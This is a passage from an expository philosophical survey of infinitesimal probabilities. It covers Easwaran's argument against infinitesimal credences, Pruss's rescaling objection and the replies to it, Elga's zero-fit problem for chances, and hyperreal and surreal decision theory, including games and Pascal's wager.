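4. The existence of a function that turns real-number inputs into nonreal hyperreal outputs is independent of ZF.

Easwaran concludes that nobody has infinitesimal credences in ordinary propositions, which are those one can state without mentioning hyperreal numbers or similar objects.

The last premise is a mathematical result. ZF holds in Solovay's model, where every set of real numbers has a length, but a hyperreal field produces a set without one. To construct such a set, write the real numbers between 0 and 1 in binary, let N be an infinite hypernatural number, and let D be the set of real numbers whose extended list of digits has a 1 in place N. Changing finitely many ordinary digits of a number does not affect whether it is in D. By a standard theorem, a set with this property has length 0 or 1 if it has a length.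 But swapping the 0s and 1s turns D into its complement, apart from a set of length 0, so D would have to have length 1/2, and it therefore has no length.

Easwaran supports the premise about complexity by appealing to the Church–Turing thesis, which states that a Turing machine, an idealized computer, can compute every intuitively computable function. Some authors extend the thesis to all mental or physical processes. Easwaran needs a much weaker claim, because ZF can also define many functions that no computer can calculate, such as the one that determines which programs eventually stop. Someone who accepts the axiom of choice can correctly reply that a function may exist even if ZF cannot prove that it does, but this gives no reason to think that the step from a brain to a belief involves anything so complex.

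The same premise also rules out some real-valued credences. Extending de Finetti's lottery to every set of natural numbers requires a form of the axiom of choice, so by Easwaran's standard no physical person has those credences. He can accept this by saying that people have credences in fewer propositions.

Findings in physics could lead us to revise the premise about real numbers. Easwaran grants that credences might take hyperreal values if voltages in the brain could, but he doubts that this would save regularity. If a dartboard's points formed a hyperreal line, the credence that a dart hits the exact middle would have to be smaller than every infinitesimal in the physics.

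Easwaran does allow for credences that consist only in dispositions. Suppose a dart will land on a board one meter wide, and a person is unsure whether the board's points correspond to the real or the hyperreal numbers but is committed to treating equal widths as equally likely. Given that the points are hyperreal, her credence that the dart lands within x meters of the middle line is 2x, even when x is infinitesimal. In that case she has the credence without being able to grasp the proposition. But the proposition is not an ordinary one, because one cannot state it without mentioning a hyperreal number.

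A defender of infinitesimals might say that Bayesian theory describes ideal people, not physical ones. Easwaran answers that the usual idealizations remove a limitation, like imagining a surface without friction in physics. Real people can come closer to logical perfection, but he thinks infinitesimal credences add a structure that no physical person could have.

As Easwaran says, the argument applies only to Robinson's hyperreals. ZF proves that the field generated by a single infinitesimal e exists, and so does its fair lottery on finite and cofinite sets of tickets. The argument doesn't rule out a person having credence e that ticket 7 will win, and the difficulty begins when her credences have to cover every set of tickets.

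Bottazzi and Katz reply that in theories like Nelson's the infinitesimals belong to the ordinary real numbers, so there is no extra structure to criticize. This seems only to move the problem. By transfer, a function defined in ordinary mathematics, without the word "standard", gives standard outputs for standard inputs. If standard numbers completely describe a person's physical state, and such a function determines her credences from that state, then none of her credences is infinitesimal. Bottazzi and Katz treat nonstandard numbers as ideal elements of a model "with no claimed physical counterpart". Their position is consistent, but they give up the claim that a particular infinitesimal describes something in the person.

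### Doubling the infinitesimals

Pruss argues that even if people could have infinitesimal credences, they would have no reason to choose one value over another. In his example, Alice has an infinitesimal credence x that a fair coin will land heads on every toss of an infinite series, and Bob has credence 2x. Pruss asks what would make x more rational than 2x, or a better description of Alice's state of mind.

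In *internal/external distinction*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Rodríguez Caballero (2019) quotes the example and answers that Alice cannot assign an infinitesimal, because in Newton's language an infinitesimal length is smaller than any assignable length. But this phrase compares infinitesimal lengths with ordinary ones, and does not prevent a probability function from having an infinitesimal value.

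Pruss has a general method for producing such pairs. Each probability is the sum of its standard part and a remainder that is infinitesimal or 0. Multiplying every remainder by the same positive real number gives another probability function. The table shows this for a fair lottery on the natural numbers, where Bob's remainders are twice Alice's.

| Event | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket 7 wins | e | 2e |
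| An even number wins | 1/2 − e/2 | 1/2 − e |
| An odd number wins | 1/2 + e/2 | 1/2 + e |
| Some ticket wins | 1 | 1 |

Bob's probabilities are also uniform, regular and finitely additive. Suppose both of them can choose between two bets. One pays $100 if an odd number wins. The other pays $100 if an even number wins and $120 if ticket 7 wins. For Alice, the expected values in dollars are

50 + 50e and 50 − 50e + 120e = 50 + 70e.

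For Bob, they are

50 + 100e and 50 − 100e + 240e = 50 + 140e.

Both prefer the second bet, Alice by 20e and Bob by 40e.

Alice and Bob agree about every choice between bets with finitely many real-valued payoffs. If the expected values of two bets differ by more than an infinitesimal, doubling the infinitesimal parts cannot reverse the difference. If they differ only by an infinitesimal, doubling it does not change its sign. Alice and Bob also make the same choices after learning any event they thought possible. For example, if a witness says the winner is one of five tickets, both give each of the five probability 1/5. They can disagree about infinite prizes, because a prize of 1/e dollars for ticket 7 is worth $1 to Alice and $2 to Bob.

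Doubling an infinitesimal probability changes the ratio of an ordinary probability to it. In *Surreal Probabilities*, Gallow asks how much more likely a fair coin is to land heads on its first toss than on every odd-numbered toss. If the second event has probability x, the first is 1/(2x) times as likely, so doubling x halves this ratio.

Doubling can also break independence. In the earlier example of two independent coins, Alice assigns probability e to each coin landing on its edge and e² to both doing so. Bob's doubled probabilities are 2e and 2e², but independence would require 4e² for both. So if judgments of independence are facts about a person's beliefs, they can show that Alice's function describes her better than Bob's does.

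Pruss answers this with another kind of transformation. In the field generated by e, we can replace e by 2e in every formula. Each coin now has probability 2e of landing on its edge, and both do so with probability 4e², so the events remain independent. This replacement leaves the real numbers unchanged and preserves sums, products and order, so Alice and Bob still agree about all the bets. Pruss proves that in a sufficiently rich hyperreal field, every number that is not real can be moved to a different number by a transformation that also fixes the real numbers and preserves sums, products and order. By contrast, the only transformation of the real numbers that preserves sums and products leaves every number unchanged.

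This makes the choice between e and 2e look like a choice of unit, but other differences matter more. According to Wenmackers, some sets of natural numbers can have any probability from an infinitesimal to 1 minus an infinitesimal, depending on the ultrafilter. For example, let A contain the numbers above 2! and up to 3!, those above 4! and up to 5!, and so on. At most 1/100 of the first 100! numbers belong to A, but at least 100/101 of the first 101! numbers do. A's probability is infinitesimal if the ultrafilter contains the set of factorials of even numbers, and infinitely close to 1 if it contains the set of factorials of odd numbers.

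People who use these two ultrafilters will disagree about bets for ordinary sums of money. But the real-valued probabilities that extend asymptotic density to all sets differ just as widely in the value they assign to A, so this freedom is not unique to infinitesimals.

### Does transfer remove the arbitrariness?

Bottazzi and Katz object that Pruss's rescaled functions are external, so the transfer principle does not apply to them. In a hyperfinite lottery with H tickets, Alice gives each ticket probability 1/H. Bob doubles the infinitesimals, giving each ticket 2/H, so his values for the tickets add up to 2, although he still gives the whole set probability 1. His function therefore violates hyperfinite additivity, which holds for every internal probability. Once the hyperfinite set of tickets is fixed, the only uniform internal probability on it gives each ticket 1/H.

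The objection also applies to Pruss's other transformation, because by transfer the only internal transformation of the hyperreals that preserves sums and products is the identity.

In mathematics, this is a serious defect. *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals* (2020) points out that external objects do not even exist in Nelson's theory. It also recalls two tests for a useful theory of infinitesimals: whether it can prove the mean value theorem and whether it can define integrals by adding infinitesimal amounts. Felix Klein and Abraham Fraenkel had observed that the theories of their time could not do this satisfactorily. Robinson's theory can, because of the transfer principle.

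The objection also has some force for beliefs. If the possibilities a person recognizes are H tickets, and she can add their probabilities by the rules for finite sums, then giving each ticket a probability of 2/H is incoherent because the total would be 2.

But the arbitrariness returns in the choice of H. Suppose Alice models the endless series as H tosses and Bob models it as H − 1 tosses. Both use internal probabilities, and transfer applies to both. Alice gives the run of heads probability 1/2^H, and Bob gives it twice as much. This reproduces Pruss's original example without an external function.

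Bottazzi and Katz compare the variety of hyperfinite spinners to the choice of marking a circle from 0 to 360 or from 0 to 2π. The comparison is not exact, because changing the circle's scale leaves the probability of every event the same, while changing H changes the probability of a single point.

The objection is also weaker when a person's credences concern only ordinary sets of tickets. The sum that comes to 2 includes tickets with infinite numbers, and Bob may have no credences about those. To show that he is irrational, one would have to argue that rational credences must come from an internal function. Bottazzi and Katz give mathematicians good reasons to prefer internal functions, but it is not clear why these reasons should apply to Bob.

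### How well do laws fit an infinite history?

If some probabilities are objective chances, the world might determine their values even though a person's beliefs cannot. Lewis held that both laws and chances depend on the whole history of the world. On his account, the laws are the regularities in the best system for describing this history, and the chances are those the system assigns. The best system has the best balance of simplicity, strength (how informative it is) and fit (the chance it assigns to the actual history).

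Elga (2003), in *Infinitesimal chances and the laws of nature*, illustrates this with a world that consists only of coin tosses, a tenth of which land heads in no simple pattern. One system treats the tosses as independent with chance 1/10 of heads, and another gives heads chance 1/2. They are about equally simple and strong, so the choice between them depends on fit. With 100 tosses and 10 heads, the first system gives the actual sequence a chance of about 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the second about 7.9 × 10⁻³¹. The first fits about 10¹⁶ times better, as it should.

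If the tosses never end, both systems give the actual sequence chance 0, so fit cannot distinguish them. Elga calls this the zero-fit problem and credits it to Ned Hall. Infinitesimals look like a natural solution because they allow every possible history to have a positive chance, so that no system has a fit of 0. They also agree with Lewis's claim that "nothing with zero chance ever happens".

Elga proves that replacing a system's chances with hyperreal ones does not help if the new chances need only be regular and infinitely close to the old ones. For any probability that gives every history 0, and any infinitesimal d, some regular hyperreal probability infinitely close to it gives every history more than d, and another gives every history less than d. A system's fit can therefore be above or below any given infinitesimal.

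The proof adapts McGee's construction, which works with any choice of infinitesimal. Choosing a much larger or smaller one changes the chances of all the histories, but leaves every probability infinitely close to its original value.

A simpler construction gives the same freedom for one history. We take a regular probability function for the system with chance 1/2, reduce all its values slightly, and give the actual sequence the infinitesimal amount this frees. If this amount is large enough, the system fits better than the one with chance 1/10, even though a tenth of the tosses landed heads. We can't assume that such adjusted functions are less simple. Elga points out that the general proof does not construct its functions explicitly, so there is no reason to expect the better-matched system to have the simpler function.

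Herzberg (2007), in *Internal laws of probability, generalized likelihoods and Lewis' infinitesimal chances*, replies that internal probabilities solve the problem in many cases, including Elga's coin and processes in which each step depends only on the one before. For the coin, we can extend the actual sequence to an infinite hypernatural number H of tosses. If k of them are heads, a system with chance p of heads gives this sequence the chance

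pᵏ(1 − p)^(H − k).

By transfer, the chance is greatest when p = k/H, as in the finite case. If the share of heads tends to 1/10 in the ordinary sequence, k/H is infinitely close to 1/10 for every infinite H. The system with chance 1/10 therefore fits better than the one with chance 1/2, by a factor of about 1.44 for each of the H tosses.

This is a good answer to Elga's example. The fit of each system still depends on H, but their ranking does not, as long as we use the same H for both. This result does not hold for the probabilities in Elga's proof because they need not obey the rule for independent tosses at infinite stages.

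However, ordinary real numbers give the same ranking. After n tosses, the ratio of the two chances is about 1.44ⁿ, which grows without limit, so we can rank the systems without assigning a chance to the whole infinite history. If the share of heads instead keeps moving back and forth between 1/10 and 1/2, the ratio has no stable trend, and the hyperreal ranking can depend on H.

Elga's own proposal also keeps real-valued chances. He judges a system by the chances it gives to simple true propositions about the history. For example, the proposition that the share of heads stays below 1/5 from some toss onward has probability 1 under the system with chance 1/10 and probability 0 under the system with chance 1/2.

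Elga also considers replacing chances with densities, as statisticians do for continuous quantities. He shows that no single underlying measure works for every possible bias of the coin, because such a measure would have to give positive probability to uncountably many disjoint sets of histories. Herzberg replies that statistical likelihoods still avoid the zero-fit problem in many practically important cases. This seems right when there are only a few systems to compare. With two, for example, the average of their probabilities can serve as the underlying measure.

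### Treating the values as a convention

Defenders of infinitesimal probabilities do not have to claim that each value is uniquely correct. Wenmackers and her co-authors call a fair lottery on a countable set "a highly underdetermined specification of a probability function". They also do not assume that every idealized example has a single correct sample space. Bottazzi and Katz add that different models of one process can represent different aspects of it, so having several models is not necessarily a drawback.

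Easwaran accepts infinitesimals as a tool too. He cites work by Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock, who use hyperreals to construct real-valued probabilities and compare this to the use of imaginary numbers in proofs about real numbers.

Even if the values are a convention, an infinitesimal probability can represent credence as a number of meters represents a length. Changing the unit changes the number but not which of two tables is longer. Similarly, Alice's and Bob's functions both make every ticket possible and two tickets twice as likely as one, and they rank all ordinary bets alike. Both also include the slight advantage of the odd numbers, which a Popper function omits. These shared features could describe a person's beliefs even if nothing about her determines whether a ticket has probability e or 2e.

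Different ultrafilters have less in common. Some make the odd numbers slightly more likely than the even ones, and others make the two equally likely. Representing someone with no opinion about this requires a set of probability functions. A range of probabilities with fixed infinitesimal endpoints would not be enough, because one could rescale the endpoints too.

Regularity still holds after this change, since every function in the set gives each ticket a positive probability. A person can therefore have a positive credence that ticket 7 will win without having any particular infinitesimal credence. But this weakens the argument that only impossible events should get credence 0, because that argument depends on every difference in confidence being represented by a difference in numbers. If some numerical differences are conventional, such as the difference between e and 2e, a defender of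 infinitesimals has to say which ones are not. The numbers alone cannot settle this, because it depends on which events the person considers more likely and which bets she prefers.

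## Infinitesimal probabilities in decision theory

Standard decision theory connects a person's credences to her choices through expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (how much the person values it) by its probability and adds the products. A rational person chooses an act with the highest expected utility. The same calculation works with hyperreal probabilities, at least for acts with finitely many outcomes. The expected utilities are then hyperreal numbers, which one can always rank because the hyperreals are totally ordered.

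### Three choices in a fair lottery

In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) imagine that someone offers Rene a free ticket in a fair lottery on the natural numbers. The ticket pays $10 if it wins, and each extra dollar is worth the same to her. Rene would rather take the ticket than refuse it, but she would not pay anything for it.

If each ticket has the infinitesimal probability e, it is worth 10e dollars to her. The table compares this with a theory in which each ticket has probability 0.

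| Choice | Probability e | Probability 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A free ticket or nothing | 10e against 0, so she takes the ticket | 0 against 0, a tie |
| Two tickets or one | 20e against 10e, so she takes two | 0 against 0, a tie |
| One ticket or a sure payment of d dollars | 10e against d, so she takes the payment | 0 against d, so she takes the payment |

In the last row, d can be any positive real number, even a millionth of a cent. A million tickets would not change her choice, because 10,000,000e is still infinitesimal.

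Chen and Rubio find Rene's preferences intuitively rational and infer that her credence in winning is a positive infinitesimal. It is positive because she prefers the ticket to nothing, and below every positive real number because she won't pay anything for it. This inference assumes that only expected utility guides her choice.

### Breaking ties without new numbers

One act weakly dominates another if it turns out at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one. Taking the free ticket weakly dominates taking nothing. With a regular probability, a weakly dominant act always has the higher expected utility. The difference in utility between the dominant act and the dominated one is never negative, and it is positive in at least one case. Regularity gives the set of such cases a positive probability, so the expected difference is positive too. Real-valued expected utility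 can guarantee only that the dominant act is no worse.

Easwaran's reply to the betting argument for regularity also applies to such ties. A person can break them by preferring the act that might do better and cannot do worse. He observes that decision theory needs more than numerical expectations anyway, because some acts with infinitely many possible outcomes have infinite or undefined expected values. He considers a higher expected value sufficient but not necessary for an act to be preferable.

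This handles the free ticket and the choice between two tickets and just one of those two. But if the choice is between tickets 3 and 8 together and ticket 20 alone, neither option dominates, since ticket 20 might win. Conditional credences can settle this case. Given that one of the three tickets wins, each has probability 1/3, so the pair is worth about $6.67 and the single ticket about $3.33. Halpern similarly notes that a Popper function captures the preference for more tickets indirectly, by conditioning on a finite set that contains all the tickets in question. Real-valued credences can therefore produce all of Rene's preferences, and those preferences don't require the infinitesimal credence that Chen and Rubio infer from them.

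Pruss's example of a coin and an unlikely event causes more trouble. Consider three bets that each pay $10 if they win. The first wins if a fair coin lands heads, the second if it lands tails, and the third if it lands heads or ticket 7 wins an independent lottery. The third bet dominates the first. But the first and second tie, and so do the second and third, even given that exactly one of the pair pays. A person who follows Easwaran's rule and treats ties as indifference could swap the third bet for the second and then the second for the first, ending up with a bet she considers worse than the one she started with. With infinitesimals, the three bets are worth 5, 5 and 5 + 5e, so she refuses the first swap. The loss she avoids is smaller than any sum of money, but avoiding it is a real advantage if a rational person should be able to rank all her options consistently.

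### An opponent's unlikely moves

Ties of this kind matter in game theory, where a player may be practically sure that an opponent will not make a certain move. Suppose a newcomer decides whether to enter a market, and the company that already controls it decides whether to start a price war if the newcomer enters. The table lists the newcomer's payoff first.

| | Company shares the market | Company fights |
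|---|---|---|
| Newcomer enters | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Newcomer stays out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

If neither player randomizes, the game has two equilibria, which are pairs of choices where neither player gains by changing only their own. In one, the newcomer enters and the company shares. In the other, the company plans to fight and the newcomer stays out. The second looks less reasonable because fighting is weakly dominated, meaning that it is worse than sharing if the newcomer enters and no better otherwise. But if the company's credence that the newcomer will enter is 0, both plans have an expected value of 2, so the company has no reason based on expected utility to drop the plan to fight.

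Now suppose the company gives entry an infinitesimal probability e. Sharing is worth

2(1 − e) + e = 2 − e,

and fighting is worth

2(1 − e) − e = 2 − 3e.

Sharing is better by 2e, which removes the second equilibrium. The lexicographic beliefs that Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel introduced in 1991 give the same result without infinitesimals. The company's main hypothesis is that the newcomer stays out, and its backup is that the newcomer enters. Both plans give 2 under the main hypothesis, but under the backup, sharing gives 1 and fighting gives −1.

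A newcomer who expects the company to reason this way can give fighting an infinitesimal probability d. Entering is then worth 1 − 2d, and staying out is worth 0, so the newcomer enters. Because d is infinitesimal but not zero, the newcomer can treat fighting as negligible without ruling it out. This resolves an apparent conflict between the two steps, since the company rejects fighting because it takes every move by the newcomer seriously, while the newcomer's decision depends on almost ignoring one of the company's moves.

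A small real probability also breaks the company's tie, but it can change choices that were not ties. Suppose planning to fight earns the company a small bonus if the newcomer stays out. If the probability of entry is 1/1,000, sharing is still the better plan unless the bonus exceeds about 0.002. If the probability is infinitesimal, any positive real bonus makes fighting better. Infinitesimals and lexicographic beliefs therefore suit a player who cares about an unlikely move only when everything else is equal.

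In 1994 the economist Peter Hammond proposed non-Archimedean probabilities for games. As Halpern describes them, their values are ratios of polynomials with nonnegative coefficients in a single infinitesimal, so Hammond doesn't need an ultrafilter. With these probabilities, the company can also update its beliefs by the ratio formula if the newcomer enters after all.

Most games that economists study have finitely many moves, and in finite spaces lexicographic and hyperreal probabilities lead to the same choices. Halpern argues that their differences in infinite spaces still matter. To explain why players avoid dominated strategies, theorists often describe each player's beliefs about the others' choices, about their beliefs, and so on. A space that includes every possible set of such beliefs is infinite, even when the game is small.

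### Choices that a Popper function leaves open

Easwaran's tie-breaking rules use only sets of possibilities, real-valued credences and conditional credences, but some preferences depend on more than these. One is the slight preference for heads over tails in Halpern's earlier example, where two hyperreal probabilities with the same Popper function lead to different choices.

Another of Halpern's examples works the same way. Four of its outcomes have probabilities 1/2 + e, 1/4 − e, 1/8 + e/2 and 1/16 − e/2. A bet that pays $1 on the second outcome is worth 1/4 − e, and a bet that pays $4 on the fourth is worth 1/4 − 2e, so the first bet is better. If we drop the infinitesimal parts, the Popper function stays the same, but both bets are worth exactly 1/4. Neither of Easwaran's methods breaks this tie, because neither bet dominates the other and, given that the second or fourth outcome occurs,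 each is worth 80 cents.

Such preferences suggest, as before, that some of the extra detail in hyperreal credences is genuine. But it is hard to think of evidence that would make someone favor one outcome by only an infinitesimal amount. In games, at least, a player can have a reason to do so, for example when two moves are equally likely under the player's main hypothesis but not under a backup hypothesis.

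### Infinite prizes

Ordinary bets do not reveal how large a person's infinitesimal credences are, since Pruss's rescaling leaves her choices among them unchanged. Infinite prizes do depend on the size. If ticket 7 has probability e, its value depends on how large an infinite prize it offers:

| Prize | Expected value of the ticket |
|---|---|
| 1/√e | √e, an infinitesimal |
| 5/e | 5 |
| 1/e² | 1/e, an infinite number |

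A decision problem must therefore specify the size of an infinite prize. The symbol ∞ in ordinary analysis does not distinguish between sizes of infinity, and ordinary analysis has no rule for multiplying ∞ by an infinitesimal.

Expected values can also be infinite when every prize is finite. Suppose ticket n pays n dollars. Given that the winner is one of the first n tickets, the average prize is (n + 1)/2 dollars, so with initial segments NAP gives the lottery an expected value of (α + 1)/2, where 1/α is the probability of each ticket. Because this value is infinite, a person who maximizes expected value would refuse any finite sum for her place in the lottery. But whichever ticket wins, she receives only a finite sum, which she would then trade for a place in a second lottery of the same kind. De Finetti's version has the same problem, since the prize exceeds any given amount with probability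 1.

### Pascal's wager

The best-known decision problem with an infinite prize is Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century wager. Pascal argued that a person should live a religious life (or "wager for God") because this brings an infinite reward if God exists and a finite loss if God does not. Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* restates the argument in three premises: salvation has utility ∞ and every other outcome has finite utility; rationality requires assigning a positive probability to God's existence; and rationality requires maximizing expected utility. Since any positive real number times ∞ is ∞, wagering for God appears to be the right choice however unlikely God's existence is.

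Hájek's best-known objection to Pascal's Wager is that its reasoning supports other actions equally well. A person could toss a coin and wager only if it lands heads. Half of ∞ is ∞, so tossing the coin has the same expected utility as wagering outright. The same is true of any plan that gives her a positive, real-valued chance of ending up religious, and Hájek argues that this may include everything she could do.

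An infinite hyperreal utility S avoids the objection, because S/2 is less than S. The rule of *stochastic dominance* also avoids it, without new numbers. Under this rule, one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of utility and a higher chance of reaching some level. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) applies the rule to several versions of the wager. A 10 percent chance of salvation is better than a 1 percent chance if the alternative to salvation is worth 10 in both cases. But if going from no chance of salvation to a 1 percent chance lowers the value of the alternative from 10 to 9, the rule permits either choice. With real-valued probabilities, the rule also doesn't rank Rene's free ticket above nothing, because both give her a probability of 0 of winning $10.

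Wenmackers (2018), in *Do Infinitesimal Probabilities Neutralize the Infinite Utility in Pascal's Wager?*, argues that a decision theory that allows both infinite utilities and infinitesimal credences should use a harmonious number system, in which every infinite number is the reciprocal of an infinitesimal and vice versa. The hyperreals meet this condition, and in them a small enough infinitesimal credence neutralizes the wager's infinite reward.

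For example, suppose salvation has utility S, wagering has utility 0 if God does not exist, and not wagering has utility 10 either way. If the person's credence in God is p, wagering has expected utility pS, so she should wager if pS is greater than 10.

| Credence p | Value of wagering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000,000 | S/1,000,000 | Wager |
| 1/√S | √S | Wager |
| 20/S | 20 | Wager |
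| 1/S | 1 | Don't wager |
| 1/S² | 1/S | Don't wager |

Wagering is right for every positive real credence, as Pascal wanted, and for some infinitesimal ones. Wenmackers compares this to a wager with a finite reward, whose success also depends on the combination of credence and utility. For example, if the reward S were a million, the credence would have to exceed 1/100,000 for wagering to be right.

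Pascal seems to have seen the difficulty. In her survey, Wenmackers quotes a passage in which he excludes cases with infinitely many chances of losing against the chance of winning. Elsewhere he allows one chance of winning among infinitely many, if the prize is "an infinity of an infinitely happy life". Hájek and Jackson call this the first reference to infinitesimal probability. If we read the prize as S² and the chance as 1/S, wagering is worth S, and Pascal's advice agrees with the hyperreal calculation.

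One could have an infinitesimal credence in Pascal's God for the same reason as in a lottery ticket's winning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* suggest that there may be infinitely many possible gods, with no reason to favor one over the rest. Treating them alike requires giving each an infinitesimal probability, but this does not determine which infinitesimal to use. If Alice's credence is 8/S and Bob's is 16/S, as in Pruss's rescaling, they agree about all ordinary bets, but Bob should wager and Alice should not.

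This decision depends only on the product of credence and utility, so the worry that an arbitrary choice of number decides how a person should live is less serious than it seems. If Bob values salvation half as much as Alice does, he should choose as she does. The product can also show in a person's behavior. Chen and Rubio imagine a man called Blaise, who has a ticket that he believes might give him salvation. At first he would not sell it at any price. After receiving a great deal of evidence that the ticket is a fake, he would sell it for some finite sum but not give it away. They conclude that his credence has become infinitesimal. The product can be inferred from the sum he would accept, but the separate values of his credence and utility cannot.

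For the ticket's expected value to go from infinite to finite, Blaise has to learn something that was infinitely less likely if the ticket was genuine than if it was a fake. If each piece of evidence only makes a genuine ticket a thousand times less likely relative to a fake, no finite number of pieces will make the expected value finite.

A person might also disregard the wager because her credence is so small. According to Hájek and Jackson, Nicholas Smith holds that in any decision a person may ignore probabilities below some positive level. Presumably she could then ignore infinitesimals before any others. But if people ignore infinitesimals in every decision, Rene has no reason to take the free ticket, and infinitesimals no longer help with weak dominance.

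A hyperreal reward may also not be what Pascal had in mind. He wrote that adding one to infinity adds nothing to it, which fits the view that nothing could be better than salvation. But with a hyperreal reward S, S + 1 is greater than S. Wenmackers answers that a larger number on the scale need not correspond to any reward.

### Surreal utilities

Chen and Rubio use Conway's surreal numbers for both utilities and credences. They let Cantor's ω stand for an infinite utility and compare gambles on a fair coin:

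| Heads | Tails | Value with ∞ | Value with ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite gain | 0 | ∞ | ω/2 |
| Infinite gain | Gain of 10,000 | ∞ | ω/2 + 5,000 |
| Infinite gain | Loss of 10,000 | ∞ | ω/2 − 5,000 |
| Infinite gain | Infinite loss | Undefined | 0 |

The second gamble is better than the first, and the first is better than the third, but with ∞ all three tie. Cantor's cardinal arithmetic does not separate them either. If the coin in the last gamble lands heads nine times out of ten, the gamble is worth 0.8ω, but with ∞ its value is still undefined. Any ordered field with infinite numbers would give the values in the last column. The surreal numbers have the further advantage of representing rewards of very different infinite sizes in a single system.

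The theory also gives definite answers when several gods offer infinite rewards, a case often raised against Pascal. In Chen and Rubio's example, Zeus rewards his own followers and damns everyone else, Athena rewards everyone, and Apollo rewards atheists and damns everyone else. Each reward is worth ω, each damnation is worth −ω, and life is worth 100 if no god exists. For a person with credences of 0.5 in Zeus, 0.3 in Athena, 0.1 in Apollo and 0.1 in no god, following Zeus has an expected utility of 0.7ω + 10 and atheism has one of −0.1ω + 10. If the credences are instead 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, atheism is better, with 0.3ω + 50 against 0.1ω + 50.

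Suppose next that Apollo's reward is infinitely larger than anything Zeus can give or take away. With the first set of credences, atheism is the best choice, because even a tenth of this reward outweighs everything else. But if the credence in Apollo is only the reciprocal of the reward, the reward adds just 1 to the value of atheism, and Zeus is again the best choice. Chen and Rubio conclude that the wager is mathematically coherent but doesn't let anyone bypass the evidence, as Pascal had hoped it would, because the right choice depends on the person's credences.

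They limit their theory to finitely many states because the theory of infinite surreal sums is still undeveloped. Their theory covers Rene's case if we count only two states, her ticket winning and her ticket losing. It does not cover bets with a different payoff for every ticket.

### The axiom that has to go

Decision theorists usually justify maximizing expected utility with a representation theorem, which proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem has four main axioms. The first two require preferences to be complete (any two options are comparable) and transitive. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better. Continuity, also called the Archimedean axiom, requires that if A is better than B and B is better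 than C, then for some real number p, a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is exactly as good as B.

Infinite utilities violate continuity. Hájek and Jackson imagine a dial that controls the chance of getting salvation instead of $0. The gamble is better than a sure $1 at every positive setting but worse at 0, so no setting makes the two equal.

Rene violates the axiom too, although all her prizes are finite. She prefers a sure $10 to her lottery ticket, and the ticket to nothing. A gamble that gives $10 with a positive real probability p is worth 10p, which is more than the ticket's value of 10e, so she prefers the gamble. If p is 0, she prefers the ticket.

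*Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* gives a medical example. Without an operation, a patient will die within weeks. The operation leads to either a long and happy life or immediate death. Assigning infinite utility to the long life would explain why a patient might prefer the operation however small its chance of success. One could equally give the long life a utility of 1 and the few extra weeks an infinitesimal utility. Whether we call the numbers infinite or infinitesimal depends on the choice of unit, which fits Wenmackers's condition of harmony.

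Several theorems do not assume the usual continuity axiom. Halpern reports that Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel proved one for finitely many states. If utilities are real, a preference ranking can be represented with lexicographic probabilities exactly when it can be represented with hyperreal probabilities. Pedersen's *Comparative Expectations* (2014) starts from comparisons between gambles and uses a standard of coherence that requires weak dominance but not the Archimedean axiom. Any coherent comparisons can be extended to a complete ranking that satisfies independence. Hans Hahn's 1907 embedding theorem implies that such a ranking has a numerical representation in which some values may be infinitesimal compared with others.

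Marcus Pivato's *Additive Representation of Separable Preferences over Infinite Products* (2014) applies almost directly to the fair lottery. Suppose that swapping the payoffs of two tickets never matters, and that comparing two bets depends only on the tickets where their payoffs differ. Pivato proves that if the bets differ on finitely many tickets, they can be compared by adding the differences in utility. For example, a bet that yields 10 units of utility if ticket 3 or 8 wins is better than one that yields 10 if ticket 20 wins, because 10 + 10 − 10 is positive. This comparison needs no probabilities. Infinitesimals, or something like them, become useful when bets differ on infinitely many tickets, as when one compares a ticket with a sure payment.

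Chen and Rubio keep all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms but let the probabilities in them be surreal numbers. Rene's preferences then satisfy continuity, because a gamble that gives $10 with infinitesimal probability e is exactly as good as her ticket. However, the axioms now cover preferences between gambles with infinitesimal chances, so someone who doubts that such gambles make sense will not find the theorem persuasive.

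The revised continuity axiom also excludes some people whom the theory might be expected to cover. Chen and Rubio describe Theresa, who has credence 0.6 in Odin and 0.4 in Ra, each of whom offers a reward of ω. No sum of money could persuade her to switch to Ra, because switching would lower her expected reward by 0.2ω. But if her credence in Odin exceeded her credence in Ra by only 1/ω, switching would lower her expected reward by only 1, and a payment of $2 would be enough to persuade her. Chen and Rubio acknowledge that their theory cannot describe a believer who refuses every bribe however small the difference in credence.

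Giving up ordinary continuity also means accepting Easwaran's point that infinitesimal bets have no fair price in money. He thinks that utilities, too, come only in real amounts. A defender of infinitesimals can instead measure the value of these bets in lottery tickets. One ticket that pays $10 is worth exactly as much as ten different tickets that pay $1 each. This gives exact exchange rates between infinitesimal bets, but not between those bets and money.

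The lack of a price also limits how often infinitesimals affect a decision. If collecting the free ticket takes Rene a second, and she values that second at any positive real amount, she should not collect it. When all the stakes are finite, infinitesimal probabilities matter only if the options are otherwise tied or differ in value only by an infinitesimal.
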